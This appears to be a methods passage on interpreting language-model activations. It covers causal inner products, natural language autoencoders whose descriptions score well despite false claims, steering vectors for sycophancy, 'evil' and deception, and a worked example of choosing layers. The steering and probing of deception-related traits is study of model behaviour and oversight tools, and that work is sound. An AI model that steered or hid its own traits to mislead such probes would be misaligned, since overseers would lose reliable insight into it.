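Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed an alternative to the ordinary dot product that does not depend on such stretching. It applies to the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation with an output vector for each token. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* in their paper's title is the idea that a model represents concepts as directions. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, a causal inner product is one that gives 0 for the directions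 of any two such concepts. Their concrete version is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where u and v are concept directions among the output vectors, such as the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", and C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. Dividing by the lengths that this product defines gives a cosine, which equals the ordinary cosine after whitening.

The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the film example have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. If the output vectors have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0. Stretching the first axis multiplies the product of the first coordinates and the variance by the same factor, so the result stays at 0. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any invertible change to the output vectors, with a matching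 change to the final activations, leaves the model's probabilities the same. The causal inner product also stays the same under these changes.

The product also connects reading a concept from the output vectors with steering. Adding αC⁻¹u to the final activation changes the gap between the raw scores of two words that differ in concept v by

α vᵀ C⁻¹ u

which is 0 when u and v are independent in this sense. Steering French up should therefore leave the balance between "king" and "queen" alone. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), Park and colleagues found linear representations for a wide range of concepts in LLaMA-2 and used them for both interpretation and control.

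Two concepts being perpendicular under this inner product is weak evidence that they are independent. Golechha and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, object that almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, and that whitening can also make them so. A fairer test would check whether related concepts have clearly higher values than independent ones.

The method also relies on C, which describes the output vectors at the end of the network, and an activation at layer 15 still has many layers to pass through before it reaches them. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes steering without side effects as the ideal case under these assumptions, so a researcher who steers at a middle layer still has to measure the side effects.

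### Explanations that identify an activation but are wrong

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English and reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards a high cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction. Denamganaï used a released NLA for layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to test whether a high cosine means the description is true.

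Given a description of an activation, the reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, against 2.5% by chance. A second language model then rewrote each description to include a false claim, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. With the false versions, the reconstructor still picked the right activation in 94.9% of cases.

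The angles show why. A reconstruction was about 22 degrees from the true activation on average, which is a cosine of 0.93. Changing one token of the description moved the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, and almost perpendicular to the existing error. For a perpendicular move,

cos(new error) = cos(22°) × cos(1.6°)

so the error grows to 22.06 degrees and the cosine falls by about 0.0004. In the tests, a false claim added 0.06 degrees to the error on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The description of a different conversation added almost 24 degrees. The reconstruction score therefore penalised a true description in other words more than a false one in nearly the same words.

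The reconstructor may still be slightly sensitive to truth. It favored the true description over versions with one false claim 60.2% of the time, compared with 48% to 51% for versions with one word swapped mechanically. The difference is modest, and the test covered one NLA and at most 40 conversations. All the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone with the transcript could have caught them. The study did not test claims about what a model plans or intends, which would be harder to check.

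Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same distinction with an invented example. Suppose a description contains two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region. If so, a false second claim would score as well as a true one, as long as its wording led to a nearby vector. They note that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims about the text raised reconstruction error more than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text also raised it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training.

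Steering tests an explanation better than a reconstruction score does, because it can show whether a direction affects the model's output. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA described a Claude model as planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version and steered with the difference between the two. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the direction affects the choice of rhyme. Steering still leaves open what an activation represents. In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of a task about even numbers changed the model's outputs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the choice, but argue that it could represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards a particular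 output rather than a "belief".

### Different vectors with the same effect

Two steering vectors can have a cosine near 0 and still produce the same behaviour. For example, in *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce the changes in activations that a prompt causes. One version added a vector only at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and another added a vector at every layer. For sycophancy, the two versions' vectors at layer 16 were almost perpendicular.

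Both methods steered the model toward the traits. With the strength set so that answers scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, the average trait score across sycophancy, "evil" and hallucination was 79.3 for the single-layer method and 98.9 for the all-layer method. These scores are not exactly comparable with the cosines, which are for sycophancy only.

Heyman and Vandeputte explain the low cosine by noting that a single-layer vector has to produce the whole effect at once, while an all-layer vector only has to add to what the earlier layers have already done. Suppose 16 layers each add a vector of the same length, all perpendicular to one another. Adding their total as a single vector at layer 16 would produce exactly the same activation there, but the cosine between that single vector and the last of the 16 is 1/√16, or 0.25.

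Two all-layer methods also learned vectors with low cosines to each other, although both brought the activations close to those under the prompt from the early middle layers on. Sinii and colleagues' reasoning vectors looked unrelated where they entered the network but had similar effects at its output. Braun's vectors from seven prompt formats steered about equally well despite cosines as low as 0.07. It is therefore better to compare the total changes in activations, at the steered layer and at the end of the network, than the vectors themselves.

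Two steering vectors with a high cosine similarity can still have different effects. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.95, the difference between them is 32% as long as either one. At 0.99 it is 14%. Steering with the second vector is the same as steering with the first plus this difference, so the results can differ if the model is sensitive to the direction of the difference.

Noise in the estimates also lowers cosines. If the difference vectors in a set of contrast pairs have an average pairwise cosine of A, two steering vectors computed from separate samples of n pairs have an expected cosine of about

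1 / (1 + (1 − A)/(nA))

With A = 0.1 and ten pairs per sample, the expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction is 0.53. A cosine of 0.5 between the vectors for "dishonest" and "evasive" would be about as high as it could be. With 100 pairs, the expected value is 0.92, and a cosine of 0.5 would point to a real difference. Splitting each set of pairs in half and comparing the two halves gives this ceiling from the data.

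### When a cosine counts as evidence

Despite these problems, cosine similarity takes little compute and is often predictive. ILO predicts how well a model's skills carry over to other languages. Schiekiera and colleagues predicted 69% of the variation in cosines between words from other measures of similarity, including the model's own word associations. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searching only the layers with high cosines between difference vectors cut the number of trials by about 40%. These results mostly come from comparing cosines within one layer, or across layers for the same inputs, and do not rely on a single value being high.

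Interpreting a cosine similarity requires a null distribution, meaning the cosines we would expect if the claim being tested were false. Suppose an English sentence and its French translation have a centred cosine of 0.30. Random pairs of sentences have a mean cosine of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the translation is 6 standard deviations above them and looks extremely similar. But if non-matching English and French sentences on the same topic have a mean of 0.24 and the same standard deviation, the translation is only 1.2 standard deviations above them. The cosine then shows that the model represents the topic similarly in both languages, but it is little evidence that the model does the same for the specific meaning.

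The choice of comparison pairs determines what a cosine similarity is evidence of. These pairs should match the tested pair in length, format and topic, and differ from it only in the content in question. The formula for shuffled labels turns the comparison into a p-value. If the researcher searched many layers, the comparison pairs have to go through the same search.

It also helps to check which directions produce the similarity. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching coordinates after both vectors are scaled to length 1, so a few large products can account for most of it. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses independent component analysis to rotate and rescale word vectors onto axes that tend to have a recognisable meaning. Each product then measures how much meaning two words share on one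 axis, and the paper gives a test for which axes contribute more than expected by chance. If most of the cosine similarity between two conversations comes from a programming axis, it is not evidence that both are deceptive.

When a few directions dominate a model's representations, rank-based metrics can be more reliable than cosine similarity. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of a model's geometry that indicates when cosine is reliable.

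The table lists what a cosine should beat before it supports each claim, and which test would come closer to settling it.

| Claim | Compare the cosine with | What a clear difference supports | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs have the same content for the model | Centred cosines of pairs matched for length, format and topic | The inputs are close in the directions that vary most at that layer | Probe for the content, with new topics held out |
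| Two vectors represent the same concept | Vectors from shuffled labels, and two halves of the same data | Both vectors estimate a similar direction | Steer with each and compare the changes at the output |
| Two concepts are independent | Concepts known to be related | The directions overlap less than related ones do | Steer one concept and measure the other |
| An explanation of an activation is right | The same explanation with one false claim | The explanation fits better than that specific alternative | Edit the explanation, steer with the difference and check the predicted change |

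## A worked example with three layers ranked by each score

Scores computed from the same activations can rank layers differently. The example below uses made-up numbers that are simple enough to check by hand. A researcher has texts on many topics, half with a property and half without, and wants to choose between an early, a middle and a late layer.

Each activation is the sum of four parts:

h = m + t ± c + e

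Here m is the mean that all inputs share, t is the offset of the input's topic, and e is noise specific to the input. The class offset c is added for inputs with the property and subtracted for the others. All the parts are perpendicular to each other, at least on average, and so are the offsets of different topics and the noise of different inputs. Every topic has equal numbers of both classes.

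| Squared length | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mean, M | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Topic, T | 25 | 3 | 40 |
| Class, B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Noise, N | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The variance V excludes only the shared mean, so it is 40 at the early layer, 10 at the middle layer and 60 at the late layer. The property accounts for 2.5%, 30% and 6.7% of it, respectively. The class offset is longest at the late layer, but it accounts for the largest share of the variance at the middle layer.

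### Deriving the scores

Two inputs from opposite classes and on different topics share only the mean, and their class offsets point in opposite directions, so their dot product is M − B. Each activation has length 10, so the raw cosine is (M − B)/100, which is 0.59, 0.87 and 0.36 for the three layers. Choosing the layer with the lowest cosine between opposite classes therefore selects the late layer. It would select the same layer if the activations had no class offset (B = 0), because the cosines would then be 0.60, 0.90 and 0.40.

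Maraia and colleagues used this rule for syllogisms and chose a nearest neighbour as each opposite example. In this example, a nearest neighbour would share the input's topic, which would raise the cosine to (M + T − B)/100. The cosines become 0.84, 0.90 and 0.76, and the late layer still ranks first.

After centring, the gap between same-class and opposite-class cosines is 2B/V, or 0.05, 0.60 and 0.13, and the middle layer wins.

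For directional agreement, the researcher pairs inputs from opposite classes on the same topic. The mean and the topic cancel, which leaves a difference vector of 2c plus the noise of both inputs. Its squared length is 4B + 2N, and two such vectors have a dot product of 4B, so their average cosine is

4B / (4B + 2N) = 2B / (2B + N)

The agreement scores for the three layers are 0.125, 0.60 and 0.33, so the middle layer also ranks highest on this measure. If the researcher paired the same inputs at random across topics, the scores would fall to 0.05, 0.46 and 0.125. The steering vector would not change because, as Braun points out, pairing affects the agreement score but not the difference in means.

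Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose a signal-to-noise ratio. It divides the squared length of the difference in means by the total variance within the two classes:

4B / (2(T + N)) = 2B / (T + N)

The ratio is 0.05, 0.86 and 0.14 for the three layers. When classes are of equal size, it always ranks layers in the same order as the centred gap, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The ratio predicted steering on multiple-choice questions. Across 38 data sets, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six models. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between data sets, which is closer to comparing layers for one behaviour, the correlation was 0.74 and the rank correlation was 0.56.

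TopoSteer, from Nguyen and colleagues, scores each layer by the length of the tree that connects its difference vectors. Here all the difference vectors in a layer are equally far apart, so the length of one line of the tree is enough to rank the layers. If standardising shrinks every direction equally, that length is proportional to 2√(N/V) in the plain version and equal to √(2 − 2A) in the unit-length version, where A is the directional agreement.

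| Score | Early | Middle | Late | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw opposite-class cosine (lowest wins) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.36 | Late |
| Centred gap | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.13 | Middle |
| Directional agreement, same-topic pairs | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.33 | Middle |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 | Middle |
| TopoSteer, plain | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.03 | Middle |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 1.32 | 0.89 | 1.15 | Early |
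| Topic-mean baseline, cosine | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 | – |
| Topic-mean baseline, FVE | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.67 | – |

Each of the three layers ranks first on at least one score. The early layer ranks first on the unit-length TopoSteer score because the pairs agree least there. No calculation on these numbers can determine whether steering would work best at that layer.

### What the topic mean already explains

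The last two rows give the scores of a predictor that returns m + t, the average activation for the input's topic. Its cosine with the true activation is √((M + T)/100), and its FVE is T/V. The predictor contains no information about the class, yet its cosine is at least 0.89 at every layer.

A method whose reconstructions had a cosine of 0.95 would do better than the topic mean at the early and late layers and worse at the middle one. At the early and late layers, the topic mean's FVE is within the range Šekrst and Geld give for natural language autoencoders on real text.

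The layer also determines how much a reconstruction score depends on getting the class right. Suppose a description always gives the correct topic. The FVE is then:

| Description | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Topic and correct class | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Topic and wrong class | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.47 |

At the early layer, a description with the wrong class scores only 0.10 below a correct one. A change of wording could easily hide a difference that small, as in Denamganaï's tests of a real autoencoder.

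A layer with a small centred gap can still support a good probe. Suppose the noise spreads evenly over 20 directions, one of which is the class direction. The discriminability index d′ along that direction is then 2√(20B/N), which is 2.4 at the early layer, 7.7 at the middle layer and 4.5 at the late layer. These values correspond to an AUROC of 0.95 at the early layer and above 0.99 at the other two. The middle and late layers would therefore be nearly tied in a labelled sweep, although their centred gaps are 0.60 and 0.13.

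### Giving each class its own topic

Now suppose every text with the property is about money and every text without it is about gardening. After centring, the topic offsets are +t and −t, with the same squared length T as before. Each text's topic offset now has the same sign as its class offset, so T is added to B in every score.

| Score on the confounded data | Early | Middle | Late | Layer chosen |
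|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred gap, 2(T + B)/V | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.47 | Late |
| Directional agreement | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 | Late |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | Late |
| Cosine of steering vector with topic direction | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.95 | – |

The choice changes to the late layer, and every score is higher than on the balanced data. The late layer separates money from gardening very well, and topic accounts for 91% of the squared length of its steering vector. Shuffling the labels would not expose this problem, because the real gap of 1.47 is far larger than any gap from shuffled labels.

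The plain TopoSteer score still picks the middle layer, because adding the same topic difference to every difference vector doesn't change the distances between them. But topic now accounts for half the squared length of the steering vector at that layer, so choosing the correct layer would not fix the vector.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a milder confound in real data. They grouped the instructions for ten concepts into five topics and drew about 90% of the examples from one topic. The steering vector then had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so the topic made up about 72% of its squared length. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Their method, which keeps directions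 where the target concept varies more than other concepts do, reached 0.543 without topic labels. They steered at a fixed layer, so the experiment doesn't test how the confound affects the choice of layer.

In the constructed example, t and c always appear together with the same sign in the confounded activations, so no calculation on those activations alone can distinguish them. The researcher needs new texts, some about money without the property and some about gardening with it.

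Same-topic pairs built from these texts bring the agreement back to 0.125 in the early layer, 0.60 in the middle layer and 0.33 in the late layer, which are drops of 0.66, 0.15 and 0.51. Comparing only inputs on the same topic also returns the gap to its original values, because two such inputs have a centred cosine of (T + B)/V if they share a class and (T − B)/V if they don't, a difference of 2B/V.

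Twenty matched pairs are enough to detect the error at the late layer. A steering vector computed from them would have an expected cosine of about 0.95 with the true class direction but about 0.29 with the confounded steering vector. A value that far below 0.95 means that the confounded vector mostly represents something other than the property.

### The steps in order

1. Choose the inputs. Write both members of each pair on the same topic and at a similar length, and cover many topics. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions, pairs each question with a higher-grade variant on the same topic. Length needs matching even if you centre the activations. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cut online comments to fixed lengths and found an average centred similarity of 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Stop if topic or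 length alone predicts the class with an AUROC clearly above 0.5, and rewrite the inputs.

2. Split the data by topic before looking at any layer. Use one set of topics to build probes or steering vectors, another to compare layers and a third for the final test. Stop if you have only a handful of topics, and collect more.

3. Run the inputs once and save the activations at every layer. Measure the cosine between unrelated inputs in the same format, then centre on a balanced reference set. Stop if the raw cosines hardly vary at all, as in Wagh and Singh's Mamba experiment, and save the activations at higher precision or use a different vector for each input.

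4. Score the layers with the centred gap and with directional agreement on same-topic pairs. Shuffle the labels within pairs, and compare the highest real score over all layers with the highest shuffled ones. Redraw the pairs to see whether the same layers stay on top. Stop using geometry to narrow the search if the scores don't beat the shuffles or if the ranking changes with each redraw. A probe may still work, so go on to a sweep of all the layers.

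5. Compare the result with predictors that lack the information you care about. For a reconstruction method, use the topic mean. For a probe, use the topic label or a much smaller model. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866 and beat all 200 label shuffles from layer 16 onwards. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question, because the prompts themselves gave part of the answer away. Stop if your method does no better than such a baseline.

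6. For probing, run a labelled sweep and score each layer on topics that the probe has not seen. Expect a plateau. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested ten depths in three models and found that the best layer beat the one used in the paper by at most 0.006 AUROC. Stop comparing layers once their differences are smaller than the standard error, and take one from the middle of the plateau. If even the best layer falls to the baseline on new topics, collect different training data before trying more layers.

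7. For steering, run a separate sweep. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, the five neighbouring layers with the largest steering effect were 11–15 for deception, which include the probing layer, but 6–10 for high stakes and sycophancy, which end nine or ten layers below it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) has a cheaper procedure than a full grid. It scans every layer at strengths of +1 and −1, then tests the nine layers around the best one at eight strengths between −2 and 2. It picks the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it. For a 32-layer model, this takes at most 136 settings, compared with 256 for all layers and strengths. Include random directions of the same length and a fluency limit. Stop if no layer beats the random directions within that limit, whatever the geometric scores were.

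8. Test the chosen layer and strength once on the saved prompts, and measure the behaviour you want to change. Bajwa and Poesio steered the model towards seeing conversations as high-stakes. On unfamiliar conversations, its yes-or-no judgement moved by 1.34 times the normal difference between the classes, but a language model's rating of its written replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Count the prompts that moved the wrong way too, because an average can hide them. Their share was 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt format, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Stop if the gain is within the range of the random directions or if too many prompts move the wrong way for your purpose. Choosing another layer after seeing these results requires a new set of test prompts.
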